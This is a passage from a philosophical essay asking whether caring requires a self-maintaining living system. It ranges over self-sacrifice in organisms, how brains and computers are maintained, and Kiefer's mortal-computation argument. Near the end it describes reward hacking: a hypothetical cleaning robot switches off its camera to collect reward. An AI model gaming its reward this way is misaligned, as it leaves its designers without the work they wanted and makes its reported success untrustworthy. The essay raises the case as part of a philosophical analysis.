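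This section uses survival probability in place of negative entropy, the quantity they mainly use. A system has high entropy when it could be in any of a great many states with similar probability. Only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living cell (about 1 in 2^46,000,000 for *E. coli*, on an estimate they cite), so a cell with high entropy is almost certainly dead. But a system can also have low entropy without being alive. Survival probability avoids that problem, but to use it in a real case you have to specify which arrangements count as a living cell.

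They also scramble only part of the information, to find out how much of it the system needs. In one example, a system has 1,001 bits of information. One bit tells it which of two places contains food, and the other 1,000 make no difference to its survival, so only one bit is meaningful. In another, a simulated agent starts in the middle of a row of five places and knows exactly which one contains food. This knowledge takes about 2.32 bits, but only about 1.37 are meaningful, because the agent can reach food in any of the three middle places immediately and doesn't need to tell those places apart.

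This fits Varela's description of the bacterium well, although Kolchinsky and Wolpert stress that the scientist still chooses how to measure viability. But a system can have a lot of meaningful information in their sense without maintaining itself. Scrambling the altitude readings in airliners' autopilots would make many of the planes crash, so those readings are highly meaningful. A mother's knowledge that her grown-up daughter has recovered from an illness may have no effect on how long the mother lives, in which case it would count as meaningless, although she cares about it a great deal. The measure therefore shows how far a system's existence depends on its information, which is not the same as what the system cares about.

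### Flames and storms

A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns. A hurricane draws in the warm, moist air that powers it. Few people believe that a flame cares about wax, but if self-maintenance gives a system a stake, flames and storms would seem to have one.

Jaeger answers that an organism uses energy to build structures that direct its chemistry, such as enzymes and membranes, and that these structures help to produce one another. A flame, by contrast, doesn't make its own wick. Requiring adaptivity also excludes flames, because a candle does nothing to find more wax when it is running low.

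Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure gives a similar result for storms. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air would be in much the same condition an hour later, because they depend on warm water but not on any information about where they are. But if you moved birds that had hidden food for the winter to different forests, they couldn't find their stores and more of them would die within the year.

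These answers seem to exclude flames and storms, but they don't all support the constitutive claim equally. Robots can also seek out what they need and use information about where to find it. Only Jaeger's answer depends on a system producing its own parts.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle faces a similar objection. The principle starts from the fact that a living thing stays within a limited range of states. A fish stays in water, for example. Friston calls a sensory state surprising if it is improbable for that kind of system. A system can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can, however, reduce a related quantity called free energy:

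free energy = surprise + the error in the system's implicit guess about what is causing its sensory states

The error is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. A system can reduce free energy by improving its guess or by acting to change what it senses. This suggests that sugar matters to a bacterium because running out would put it in states where living bacteria are rarely found.

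But the principle also applies to things to which nothing seems to matter, as Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) accept in *The Problem of Meaning*. When two pendulums hang from the same beam, each moves the beam and so affects the other, until they swing in time. We can describe each pendulum as inferring the other's motion and reducing free energy. Researchers have described pebbles in these terms too. So reducing free energy can't be what makes sugar matter to the bacterium.

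Kiverstein and colleagues call what the pendulums do "mere active inference". In their "adaptive active inference", a system compares possible sequences of actions and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy. The choice depends on how likely the actions are to bring about what the system prefers and how much it will learn from them. Their example is a bacterium that Tschantz and colleagues simulated in 2020. It tumbled while it could still learn from tumbling, and ran when it expected running to bring it towards its preferred conditions.

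Critics doubt that this captures adaptivity. Di Paolo and colleagues object that a system that keeps returning to the same set of states retains no trace of its history, whereas organisms change in lasting ways as they grow and learn. Aguilera and colleagues object that the mathematics applies only when a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically, while an adaptive organism regulates the exchange itself. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the principle provides idealised models that can describe an organism over the long run even if it temporarily violates their assumptions.

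Even if that reply works, the distinction that rules out pendulums doesn't rule out chess programs, which also compare sequences of actions but don't maintain themselves. Kiverstein and colleagues rely on enactive ideas like Varela's, rather than the free energy principle, to explain where a system's values come from. They also present the simulated bacterium as a model of self-sustaining behaviour, not of metabolism. If its programmers had made it prefer acid to sugar, it could have pursued acid by the same method unharmed, whereas a real bacterium with that preference would probably have died.

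## Creatures that die for what they care about

Sugar seems to matter to a bacterium because it keeps the bacterium alive. But some living things act in ways that end their lives, and some people care a great deal about what will happen after they die. These cases are hard to explain if things matter to a system only because they help it continue to exist.

Cases of self-sacrifice threaten the main argument for the constitutive claim, though they don't directly refute the claim itself. A father who drowns while saving his daughter has a beating heart and healing skin until he dies, so his caring belongs to a self-maintaining system, as the claim requires. But according to premise 3 of the argument, a system has something at stake only if its existence depends on its own activity. The natural explanation is that its existence is what is at stake. If the father has more at stake in his daughter's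 survival than in his own, that explanation is at best incomplete.

### Bacteria, bees and salmon

Viruses called phages multiply inside bacteria, then burst them and release copies that infect their neighbours. Some bacteria have a defence that kills an infected cell before the phage can burst it. *Environmental T4-Family Bacteriophages Evolve to Escape Abortive Infection via Multiple Routes* (Chen, Akusobi and colleagues, 2017) examines a defence in which the cell makes a toxin and a molecule that keeps it harmless. Infection by certain phages breaks up this pairing. The toxin then stops the cell growing and eventually kills it, so the phage produces few copies or none. Chen and colleagues liken this to an "altruistic suicide", because it protects the cell's siblings.

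In another case, the dying cell gives up almost nothing, because it would almost certainly have died anyway. Owen, Wenner and colleagues (2021), in *Prophages encode phage-defense systems with cognate self-immunity*, infected *Salmonella* bacteria with and without a working protein called BstA. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the cells survived in either group, but the phage multiplied about 136-fold in cells without BstA and failed to multiply in cells with it. When the team infected about one cell in a thousand, those cells burst in both populations, but the infection spread to their neighbours only in the population without BstA. The gene for BstA usually belongs to another phage, which lies dormant in the bacterium's DNA and can block the protein when it multiplies. The defence may therefore serve the dormant phage as much as the bacterium.

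Few people would say that the infected cell cares about its neighbours, but BstA is still hard to explain on the organisational account of norms. On that account, a part's function is what it contributes to the whole that maintains it, and the protein does nothing to keep the infected cell alive. Defenders of the account must either treat the population as the whole or deny that BstA has a function.

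A honeybee that stings a mammal also dies. Her barbed sting catches in the skin, comes away from her abdomen and keeps pumping venom. It also releases an alarm scent that draws other bees to the same target. Ramirez-Moreno, Galizia and Nouvian (2025), in *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence*, contrast stinging with another way of raising the alarm, in which a bee runs into the hive and fans the scent from her exposed sting. This probably recruits more defenders, and it takes her to safety.

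The honeybee may have no idea that stinging will kill her. Stingless bees, which bite, provide slightly better evidence. For *Appetite for self-destruction* (2014), Shackleton, Al Toufailia and colleagues waved a black felt flag at the nests of 12 species in Brazil. They then tested 30 bees from each of the six most aggressive species by gripping their wings with forceps and pulling while the bees were biting the flag. A bee could escape by letting go. In one species, 83 per cent held on until they were too badly damaged to fly, while in the least persistent, 7 per cent did. These bees kept biting as the damage happened, so a lack of foresight can't be the whole explanation. But the experiment can't distinguish concern for the nest from a jaw that simply locks.

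Sockeye salmon swim upriver from the sea, spawn, and die a week or two later. In *Reproductive Suicide*, Gems, Kern and colleagues (2021) trace these deaths to the fish's own hormones, which release energy for reproduction but weaken the immune system. Castrating the fish before they spawned raised their maximum lifespan from 4.8 to 8.5 years. In *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, Fisher and Salguero-Gómez (2026) say that the fish don't simply die of exhaustion. They find that females that breed once and die usually belong to species whose adults have a poor chance of surviving to breed again anyway, for example because the migration is so dangerous.

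Gems and colleagues compare this sort of death to demolition engineers keeping a building standing while they strip out whatever is reusable. Lampreys, which also breed once and die, break down their gut and liver but spare their heart. In its last weeks, such an animal maintains itself in order to reproduce, whereas a bacterium maintains itself by swimming towards sugar. We can't tell from this whether a salmon cares about spawning, but if it does, its own survival is not the reason.

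### A parent and a will

It is harder to doubt that people care. Suppose a ferry is sinking and a father gives the last life jacket to his daughter, knowing he will drown without it. He does this because he wants her to live, not to spare himself a lifetime of grief. If someone offered him the life jacket along with a drug that would make him forget he ever had a daughter, he could survive and feel no grief, yet most fathers would presumably refuse. His caring gives him a reason to die, so he is an exception to the instrumental claim, like the dying man who stops his treatment to save his children's inheritance.

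A will can express concern about what happens after one's death. Suppose a woman of seventy leaves her house to a lifeboat charity. By the time the charity receives it, there will be nothing left of her to maintain. She may enjoy thinking about the gift now, but she also wants the charity to get the house. If she wanted only the enjoyment, a solicitor's false assurance that the will was valid would satisfy her. If she learns that the charity wastes its money, she will change the will. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, distinguish what an agent can physically affect from what it can care about. They think a dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months, whereas people have goals that extend beyond their own lifespan.

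The father raises the same problem for the main argument as the botanist who wants her orchid to outlive her. His daughter's survival is good for him in the thin sense that it matters to him, but premise 3 requires a connection with his own survival, and the outcome he cares about is fatal to him.

### Inclusive fitness

Jaeger, who holds that an organism's first goal is to go on existing, explains most self-sacrifice by inclusive fitness. This measure counts a creature's effects on the reproduction of its relatives as well as its own reproduction. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping others tends to spread when

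r × b > c

where r is how closely the helper and the recipient are related, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and c is the number of offspring the helper loses.

Suppose the father would have had one more child if he had lived, and his daughter will have three if she does. Parents and children have a relatedness of 0.5, so r × b is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than c, the one child he gives up. A tendency to make such sacrifices can therefore spread. For a *Salmonella* cell surrounded by its clones, r is 1, and c is close to zero because the cell was about to die anyway. If the cell were alone, b would be zero. *Phage “delay” towards enhancing bacterial escape from biofilms* also says, without using the formula, that natural selection would not favour such a defence in a lone bacterium.

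This explains why creatures that die for their relatives exist, but it doesn't show that what they care about is good for their survival. The father would probably have given the life jacket to an adopted daughter too, although r would be about zero. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male* gives the similar example of an adult who can't swim but jumps into a river to save an unrelated child. A defender can reply, and may well be right, that evolution gave people a general disposition to protect children because the children near them were usually relatives. But then the father cares about the child and not about spreading his genes, and his caring still isn't for the sake of his own survival.

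Jaeger treats human suicide as an exception that inclusive fitness doesn't explain. He adds that overcoming the survival instinct takes considerable effort. This is a reason to think the instinct is strong, but a strong desire to live may not be the source of every other concern.

### Purposes from selection

The appeal to inclusive fitness also changes the source of an organism's purposes. In Jaeger's main argument, an organism has goals because it is manufacturing itself now. When he explains self-sacrifice, he appeals instead to what helped the organism's ancestors and their relatives to reproduce. Selected-effect theories base purposes on this kind of history, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the best-known versions in the 1980s and 1990s.

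On selected-effect theories, a trait's purpose is whatever earlier instances of the trait did that explains why it still exists. Millikan's favourite example is sperm, whose purpose is to fertilise an egg even though nearly all of them fail. A honeybee's sting kills the bee, but its purpose is still to drive off predators, because colonies with stinging workers survived and produced new queens. These theories therefore handle self-sacrifice easily, since a trait can have a purpose without helping the individual survive.

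For the same reason, they don't require a thing with purposes to maintain itself. A chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. It starts with random internal settings, and training adjusts them to make winning moves more likely. If some of these settings come to detect threats to the king, they are there because detecting such threats won games, much as the sting is there because it drove off predators. If the sting has a purpose for that reason, the settings seem to have one too.

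A defender can object that a program's settings don't reproduce. Neander defines functions in terms of genes and natural selection, so her definition would exclude them. But Millikan allows that trial-and-error learning can give behaviour a purpose. The philosopher Justin Garson argues that it is enough for some members of a population to outlast others because of what they do, as happens with competing connections between nerve cells. Training often adjusts settings gradually instead of keeping some and discarding others, so even Garson's definition may need broadening to cover it.

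The defender could also object that people chose what the training rewards. But a goal can come from outside and still become one's own, as with the girl whose parents made her learn the violin.

Having a purpose is not the same as caring. Nobody thinks a sperm cares about the egg, so a history of training would not by itself make the program care about checkmate. But a defender who explains the bee's sacrifice by selection can't also insist that only self-maintaining systems have purposes of their own.

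Living things can also lack a history of selection. Doctor and colleagues mention Xenobots, tiny organisms that researchers build from frog skin cells. Natural selection shaped the cells but not the Xenobots, which still behave coherently. A Xenobot is a better candidate for having purposes than the chess program if purposes come from self-maintenance, but the program may be the better candidate if they come from selection.

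### A wider self

Perhaps the bee and the father are preserving a self that is larger than one body. Doctor and colleagues define stress as the gap between an agent's present condition and its best one, and care as concern for relieving stress. An agent can start by relieving its own stress and gradually come to relieve others' stress too.

They illustrate this with cells that are joined by tiny channels called gap junctions. If an injury causes a surge of calcium in one cell, the calcium can pass directly into the next, which cannot detect that the signal came from its neighbour. The cells then react as if the injury had happened to all of them. On this account, the cells are as selfish as before, but the self they are committed to is larger.

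This works rather well for the honeybee, because a colony feeds itself, repairs its nest and replaces its dead workers. A bee that dies defending the colony is a little like a skin cell that dies protecting a body.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, also doubts that agency is essentially a drive to preserve a narrow self. He thinks living things have genuine motives and digital simulations do not. But he holds that life's basic tendency is towards variation and change, and that an organism's attachment to its particular form is secondary. He says that maintaining one's own structure whatever the consequences is characteristic of cancer. His view therefore ties caring to being alive without making it fundamentally about staying in existence. This is compatible with the father's sacrifice, but a general tendency towards change doesn't explain why the father wants this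 particular child to live.

It is also unclear how far the self can extend. The father's self would have to include his daughter, and the self of the woman who made the will would have to include strangers whom a lifeboat will rescue after her death. If the self includes whatever a person cares about, the claim that people care only about what preserves the self becomes true by definition and no longer has anything to do with feeding and repairing a body.

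Hatred is a further problem. A man may want his rival's company to collapse after his own death, but it would be strange to say that the company is part of his self and that he is trying to maintain it. Doctor and colleagues discuss an extreme case, the Buddhist figure Māra, who wants nothing for himself and only wants to prevent other beings from awakening. His concern extends to all of them, but not because he wants them to flourish.

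A wider self may also let in the machines that defenders of the constitutive claim want to exclude. Doctor and colleagues observe that AI systems often depend on people to keep them going, and suggest that in such cases we might consider the system and its maintainer together. A program that routes parcels would then belong to a self-maintaining whole, along with the engineers who look after it. The defender might answer that only the whole can care about the parcels. But the same reasoning would imply that the family loves the daughter and the father doesn't. (Doctor and colleagues can accept caring machines, since they don't restrict care to living things.)

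A defender could widen the self only where its members keep one another alive, whatever they care about. Cells with shared channels would qualify, as would bees with a shared food store. This limit makes the reply testable, but the reply would no longer cover the woman and the people the lifeboat will rescue, because they do nothing to keep her alive.

### Commitments that keep themselves going

Some defenders might say that commitments maintain themselves, much as a habit can reinforce itself each time someone performs it. The father would then be maintaining something even as he drowned. Harry Frankfurt's account of caring, set out in "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982) and developed in *The Reasons of Love* (2004), suggests what that something might be.

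Frankfurt thinks caring about something is more than wanting it. Suppose a man gives up a concert to help a friend. He may spend the evening wanting to hear the music, but if he wouldn't mind the desire fading, he doesn't care about the concert. If he does care, he is committed to the desire and will try to revive it when it weakens. Caring therefore has to last, while a desire can come and go in a moment. A person who cared about something for only a moment would be no different from someone acting on impulse.

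On this account, the father has been sustaining his commitment for years. He got up at night when he wanted to sleep, and when he lost patience he reminded himself why it mattered. Perhaps, then, people who care must maintain their commitment but need not maintain their bodies.

This would save only a much weaker version of the constitutive claim, because sustaining a commitment is self-stabilisation, not self-maintenance. A machine that protected its goals from change might satisfy at least part of the weaker condition even if people supplied its power and replaced its parts.

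A desire can also keep itself going without being a form of caring. Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict, who keeps craving a drug and wishes he didn't. The craving is very persistent, but the addict isn't committed to it, and Frankfurt thinks caring requires that commitment. A defender of the constitutive claim might argue that only a living thing can commit itself to a desire, but this would need separate support, since the desire's persistence doesn't establish it.

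The father isn't trying to preserve his own caring either, even if caring has to last for some time. If he kept the life jacket and his daughter drowned, he might go on loving her for another forty years. He gives it to her because he wants her to live, even though his love will end when he dies that night.

### Retreating to the past

A defender can give up the constitutive claim and keep the developmental one. On this view, the father can put his daughter first only because he descends from animals that had to keep themselves alive. The fear and pain that protected those animals' own bodies may have evolved to protect their young as well. Doctor and colleagues describe a simple way this could happen, in which sensors that monitor an agent's own condition begin to monitor someone else's, and the agent responds to the other's trouble much as it does to its own.

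The history relevant to a honeybee's caring includes more than her direct ancestors. Workers seldom reproduce, so hardly any bee alive today descends from a worker that died stinging. Queens and males passed on the genes for stinging because colonies whose workers stung attackers were more likely to survive. If a honeybee cares about her nest, her concern comes largely from a history in which colonies maintained themselves even though individual workers often died defending them.

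The cases of the father and the woman who made the will are consistent with the developmental claim but provide little evidence for it. Everything that uncontroversially cares is an animal, and every animal descends from organisms that maintained themselves. So we would find this history behind every known case of caring, whether or not caring required it.

The comparison is a little unfair, because we can plausibly explain how the struggle to survive could produce concern, but not how fish ancestry could be necessary for wills. But every animal has that struggle in its past, so animals can't show us whether concern can arise in any other way. To find out, we would need something that plausibly cares and has a different kind of past.

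## The living brain and the digital computer

Digital computers have no history of self-maintenance, and people already use them for some of the things brains do. If computers don't care about anything, one possible reason is that a brain maintains itself while a computer relies on someone else to maintain it. This difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because a brain also relies on other organs and software can correct some of its own faults.

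### How a brain keeps itself going

The adult brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest. Hard thinking adds very little, because most of the energy goes on work that never stops, such as pumping charged atoms back across the membranes of nerve cells.

Most neurons last as long as the person does, but the proteins in them are replaced many times. In 2010, John Price and colleagues gave mice food containing a heavy form of nitrogen and measured how quickly new proteins containing it replaced the old ones. Proteins in the brain lasted nine days on average, compared with three days in the liver.

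The proteins a neuron replaces include its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane and so determine when the neuron fires. A neuron therefore has to keep its pattern of firing while it replaces the parts that produce it. Gina Turrigiano, Larry Abbott and Eve Marder showed in 1994 that neurons can also recover a lost pattern. They studied neurons from a circuit that controls a lobster's stomach, which normally fire in bursts but fire steadily when cut off from their usual inputs. After a few days alone in a dish, the neurons were firing in bursts again. Rhythmic stimulation then returned them to steady firing. The cells seem to adjust their channels according to their calcium level, which reflects their recent activity.

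Neural circuits also stabilise themselves. In 1998, Turrigiano and colleagues gave cultured neurons from a rat's cortex a drug that blocks inhibition, and the neurons fired faster. Over the next 48 hours, the excitatory connections between them weakened, and firing returned almost to its earlier rate. When the team blocked firing instead, the connections grew stronger. This is called synaptic scaling, because a neuron seems to multiply the strengths of all its incoming connections by about the same factor. If three connections have strengths of 2, 4 and 6, scaling them by 1.5 gives 3, 6 and 9. The neuron becomes easier to excite, but the strongest connection is still three times as strong as the weakest, so whatever the brain has stored in those proportions survives.

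Keith Hengen and colleagues (2013) found something similar in living rats. They closed one eye in each animal and recorded from the visual cortex. Firing fell for two days, then returned to its original rate over the next two or three, although the eye was still shut.

At the level of the whole body, the brain often acts before anything has gone wrong. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer named this allostasis in 1988. Christopher Zimmerman and colleagues (2016), for example, recorded from neurons that make mice drink. When a thirsty mouse drank, these neurons became less active within about a minute, well before the water could have changed the make-up of its blood. If they had stayed active until the blood changed, the mouse would have drunk too much.

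A neuron builds its own ion channels, so it maintains itself as well as stabilising its activity. But it relies on the gut, lungs and heart for sugar and oxygen, and those organs depend on the brain in return. A person helps maintain her brain by eating, drinking and sleeping, but she can't decide to replace an ion channel, and she feels nothing when a neuron replaces one.

### Who looks after a computer

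A computer needs constant upkeep too. Its main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away. A circuit called the memory controller therefore makes the memory rewrite every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. Bits also flip occasionally, for example when a particle from space strikes a chip. Servers usually store 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets them correct any single flipped bit and detect any two.

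| Job | Who or what does it | Part played by the running program |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshing memory | The memory controller | None |
| Correcting flipped bits | Circuits in the memory system | None, though the operating system may stop using a bad area |
| Cooling | Fans or pumps, and a circuit that slows a chip when it gets too hot | None, except that heavy calculation produces more heat |
| Supplying power | Power stations, batteries and generators | None |
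| Replacing failed parts | Technicians | None, though monitoring software may report the fault |

Large computer systems automate more of their maintenance. Meta reported in 2024 that while it was training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 chips, faults, mostly in the hardware, interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days. Other software usually restarted the training from a saved copy, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. But the model played no part in the recovery, and people still had to replace the broken chips.

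A program is more fairly compared with a person's thoughts than with the whole person, and her thoughts don't refresh her ion channels any more than a program maintains its hardware. Neurons and processors differ more clearly, because the neurons that do her thinking also repair themselves, while a processor only calculates. A person can also act to meet her needs, for instance by making lunch. A program could do something comparable if it monitored its server's disks and ordered a replacement when one began to fail.

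### Dijkstra's ring

Software can recover from faults that nobody has identified. In 1974 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described "self-stabilising" algorithms, which return to correct behaviour from any state.

Suppose four computers, A, B, C and D, stand in a ring and share a printer, so only one should have a turn at a time. Each stores a number from 0 to 4 and can read the number of the computer before it. A has a turn when its number is the same as D's, and ends the turn by adding 1 (going from 4 back to 0). Each of the others has a turn when its number differs from the previous computer's, and ends the turn by copying that number. Now suppose a power surge scrambles all four numbers.

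| Event | A | B | C | D | Whose turn it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surge | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | B, C and D |
| B copies A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | C and D |
| C copies B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | D |
| D copies C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | A |
| A adds 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | B |

After two moves, only one computer has a turn, and this remains true from then on. The ring also recovers from any other set of numbers, although none of the computers can check the whole ring or detect a fault.

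The ring stabilises its pattern of turns as reliably as a circuit of neurons stabilises its firing, and arguably more so. But it does nothing to supply the hardware and power it runs on. If the power fails, or if the surge damages the stored rule as well as the numbers, the ring can't recover.

Presumably the ring doesn't care whose turn it is, so, like Ashby's homeostat, it suggests that self-stabilisation is not sufficient for caring. It also means that defenders of the constitutive claim can't say that living things restore themselves after a disturbance and software doesn't. They have to rely on the narrower point that living things rebuild the parts that do the restoring.

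### A planned economy and a market

Dennett's intentional stance does not give living cells special status. Late in his career, he came to think that brains differ from computers in a way he had overlooked, though he still thought brains were computers of some kind.

Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, observes that engineers give every circuit in a computer enough power regardless of how useful it has been, and that a scheduling program allocates processor time in an orderly queue. He suspects this is why people feel a computer could never care about anything. Nothing inside it risks running out of what it needs, "so it doesn't have to care." He thinks neurons, by contrast, compete for energy and raw materials as their single-celled ancestors did, and that those with more influence in the brain's networks do better. He sees no reason why silicon should be less suitable for caring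 than organic molecules.

In a 2013 talk, *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they?*, Dennett compared a computer to Marx's ideal economy, in which everyone receives according to need, and a brain to free-for-all capitalism. He used the comparison to explain how the brain reorganises itself. If experimenters stitch two of a monkey's fingers together for a few weeks, the area of its brain that represents those fingers shrinks, and some of the neurons take on other functions. Dennett described neurons as always looking for work, and said that a neuron without any will die and have its parts reused.

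The talk also discusses *Incomplete Nature*, a 2011 book by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, which Dennett reviewed in December 2013. Deacon objects that AI researchers study learning and reasoning first and leave energy, self-repair and reproduction for later. He argues that designs produced in this order will be fundamentally wrong, though the order seems reasonable for a chess program, which gets its energy from a wall socket. He calls such designs parasitical. A passage from the review, quoted in *Has Dennett Undercut His Own Position* (2015), explains that they depend on a user for their energy, upkeep, interpretation and reason for existing.

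Deacon's objection begins with Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures how much information a message can carry but assumes a sender and a receiver who agree on a code. Dennett had long supposed that a computer could fill both roles, as a vending machine can replace a sales clerk. According to Deacon, this leaves the problem unsolved, because the computer's messages must also matter to someone.

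The word "parasitical" covers two different kinds of dependence. A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food that its host has digested, yet it seems to have goals of its own if a bacterium does. So relying on others for energy can't be what deprives a computer of goals. Deacon could answer that the tapeworm still builds and repairs its own body. That is a good answer, but it returns to the constitutive claim, and the chess program's reliance on a wall socket no longer supports that claim.

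It is unclear how far Deacon changed Dennett's mind. *Romantic science or something missing* (2014) describes Dennett as moving towards the "Romantic" side, the critics who think a mechanical picture of the mind leaves out something important. But as *Questioning Computationalism* points out, Dennett had published the idea of competing neurons three years before Deacon's book. Dennett calls the book important in the talk and says he doesn't agree with it at all, but in the review he says Deacon managed to express things that he himself had only tried to say. Most likely, Deacon gave him better reasons to take seriously an idea he already half believed.

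### Do neurons work for their food?

The best evidence for Dennett's market comes from embryos. In many parts of the developing nervous system, roughly half of the neurons die, some of them because they get too little of a growth factor, a protein released by the cells they connect to. The embryologist Viktor Hamburger and colleagues showed that the number of survivors depends on how much tissue there is to connect to. When they removed a chick embryo's budding leg, most of the motor neurons that would have served it died. When they grafted on an extra leg, more motor neurons survived than usual.

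But a neuron that lacks a growth factor can die even when it has plenty of sugar and oxygen, because the shortage triggers a process by which the cell destroys itself. In laboratory dishes, researchers have kept such neurons alive without the growth factor by preventing them from making new proteins, which would not be expected to save a starving cell.

Competition of this kind doesn't explain every death either. Dennett was especially interested in the cortex, and speculated that some neurons there might have become more selfish as human culture developed. Derek Southwell and colleagues (2012) transplanted young inhibitory neurons into the cortex of mice in numbers that varied 200-fold. About the same share died whatever the size of the transplant. If the neurons had been competing for a fixed supply of something in the cortex, a larger share should have died in the larger transplants. Southwell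 and colleagues concluded that the deaths depended on the cells themselves, or on competition for signals that the cells supplied to one another.

In adults, blood flow follows activity within seconds, which looks more like a market. But the supply is generous. When Peter Fox and Marcus Raichle (1986) stimulated people's fingers, blood flow to the corresponding area of the brain rose by 29 per cent, while its oxygen use rose by only 5 per cent. Quiet regions still receive enough blood to survive. *Questioning Computationalism* gives this as a reason to doubt that idle neurons die, and for most of the adult brain the doubt seems justified. In people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex doesn't waste away from disuse, and it can respond to touch when they read Braille. The monkey's neurons also survived a change of function.

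The adult brain is therefore less of a free-for-all than Dennett suggests. Neurons compete for connections, but those that lose usually keep their food supply. If people cared because their neurons risked starvation, we would expect caring to fade as that risk receded in adulthood, but it doesn't. Dennett could reply that caring requires only that neurons competed for their lives during development, but then present competition would not be what separates a person from a computer.

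### Putting the competition into software

Even if Dennett were right about neurons, a programmer could try to reproduce the competition in software, as readers of the transcript of his talk suggest. *Questioning Computationalism* notes that genetic algorithms have done this for decades. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate solutions, discards the worst and makes altered copies of the best. Dennett's own example also supports this argument. He describes the shouting traders on a stock exchange as carrying out a computation, and says that computers were already replacing them. Prices on an automated exchange still come from competition.

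Simulation takes extra processing power. A modern computer needs far more of it to imitate an old games console faithfully than the console itself had. Imitating a neuron's metabolism and its changing connections, as well as its signals, might take much more still. That would be a good reason to build different hardware, but only for efficiency, since a simulated market still has winners and losers even when it runs slowly.

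A digital imitation of the brain may not need so much detail. One reader of *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they?* argues that evolution and programming produce similar designs from very different materials. A single mutation can give a fly legs where its antennae should be, which suggests that evolution reuses whole parts much as programmers do. If that is right, the differences between neurons and transistors may matter less than Dennett thought for what the whole system can do.

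Whether competition matters for caring is a separate question. Suppose a cleaning robot runs 1,000 small programs. Each program gets processor time when it helps to clean the floor, and the computer erases any program that uses up its time. The programs really do compete, because processor time is scarce and erasure is permanent. They face the risks that Dennett said computers lack, although technicians still charge the robot's battery and replace its chips.

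If this robot cared about the floor, the constitutive claim would be false. But it is hard to see why erasing some of its programs would make it care. A robot that cleaned just as well with 1,000 permanent programs would seem to care no less. So competition among the parts doesn't seem to be enough to make the whole care.

People show a similar gap between what their cells need and what they care about. A young neuron in a father's brain may need a growth factor to survive, but it doesn't need his daughter to catch her train, which he can care about a great deal. *Questioning Computationalism* makes this point in a note, saying that a person can consist of many little living things without their concerns becoming hers. Sahil, whose ideas the essay discusses, answers that a person is those trillions of little animals. Even if he is right, the father's concern about the train belongs to the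 cells only as a group, and we would still need to know how it arises from what each cell does to survive.

### Mortal computation

Some writers think the important difference between brains and digital computers is that a computer's software is separate from its hardware. Engineers take great care to make chips of the same model behave identically, so that a program written for one will run on all of them. In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested instead using cheap, low-power chips that differ from one another, with each learning to use its own peculiarities. He called this mortal computation, because what a chip had learned would be useless on any other and would be lost when that chip stopped working.

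Johannes Kleiner points out in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) that nobody yet has a positive definition of mortal computation. He defines it as any computation that isn't immortal, where an immortal computation is one that can be built up from standard operations that other machines can also perform. Adding two numbers on a laptop is immortal in this sense, because the laptop uses the same instructions for adding as every similar machine.

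The computation on one of Hinton's chips is mortal only in the sense that nobody can copy it to another chip. The chip itself need not be precarious, since it might lie in a drawer for years and still work perfectly when someone switched it on. It also does not maintain itself, because people would have to power and repair it.

### Kiefer's argument

Kiefer uses mortal computation to argue that present AI systems can't truly care. His argument, published in August 2025, runs roughly as follows.

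1. A system has motivation of its own only if its actions originate within it.
2. The actions of living things originate within them, because random fluctuations in their parts help to produce what the whole does.
3. A digital computer suppresses such fluctuations, so what a simulated agent does depends entirely on its program.
4. Therefore simulated agents have no motivation of their own.

A single bit illustrates the third step. Suppose a chip reads any voltage above 0.5 as a 1. If heat lowers the voltage from 1.0 to 0.97, the program still gets a 1. If the voltage falls to 0.4, the program gets a 0 and may crash. So noise either has no effect on the program or damages it. Kiefer compares this to a sign made of burning letters, where the message depends on the shape of the letters and the flickering of the flames adds nothing to it.

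Noise can contribute to a brain's processing. A signal that reaches a connection between two neurons often fails to release any transmitter, partly by chance. Kiefer thinks a person's uncertainty can simply be this kind of variation. If a mother can't tell whether the footsteps outside are her son's, her neurons may vary between states that fit "yes" and states that fit "no". A program would instead store a number such as 0.7, and the random motion of electrons in the memory chip would have nothing to do with that uncertainty.

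Kiefer connects this with reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that gets a reward whenever its camera detects no mess might switch off the camera. People do something similar when they take addictive drugs. But an addict can wish she didn't crave the drug, while Kiefer thinks the robot could have no reason to do anything but raise its score. Even if it could rewrite its reward rule, its decision to do so would have to follow from the rule it already had.

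Kiefer also does not think a better rule would solve the problem. A designer could reward the robot for keeping its battery and temperature within limits, or spread the rule across thousands of small components to make it harder to tamper with. In Kiefer's view, the robot would still be unable to question the program that determines how it uses the rule. He says living things can change their goals at every level, though often slowly and with effort.

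### Problems with the argument

The link to reward hacking gives the argument less support than it seems to. A badly chosen target can mislead a system whatever it runs on. If a company pays its inspectors for every fault they report, some of them will report faults that don't exist, even though their brains use noise. A noisy chip that learned only from the cleaning robot's reward might switch off the camera too. People can resist such incentives largely because they want other things as well, as when an inspector wants the money but also wants to be honest.

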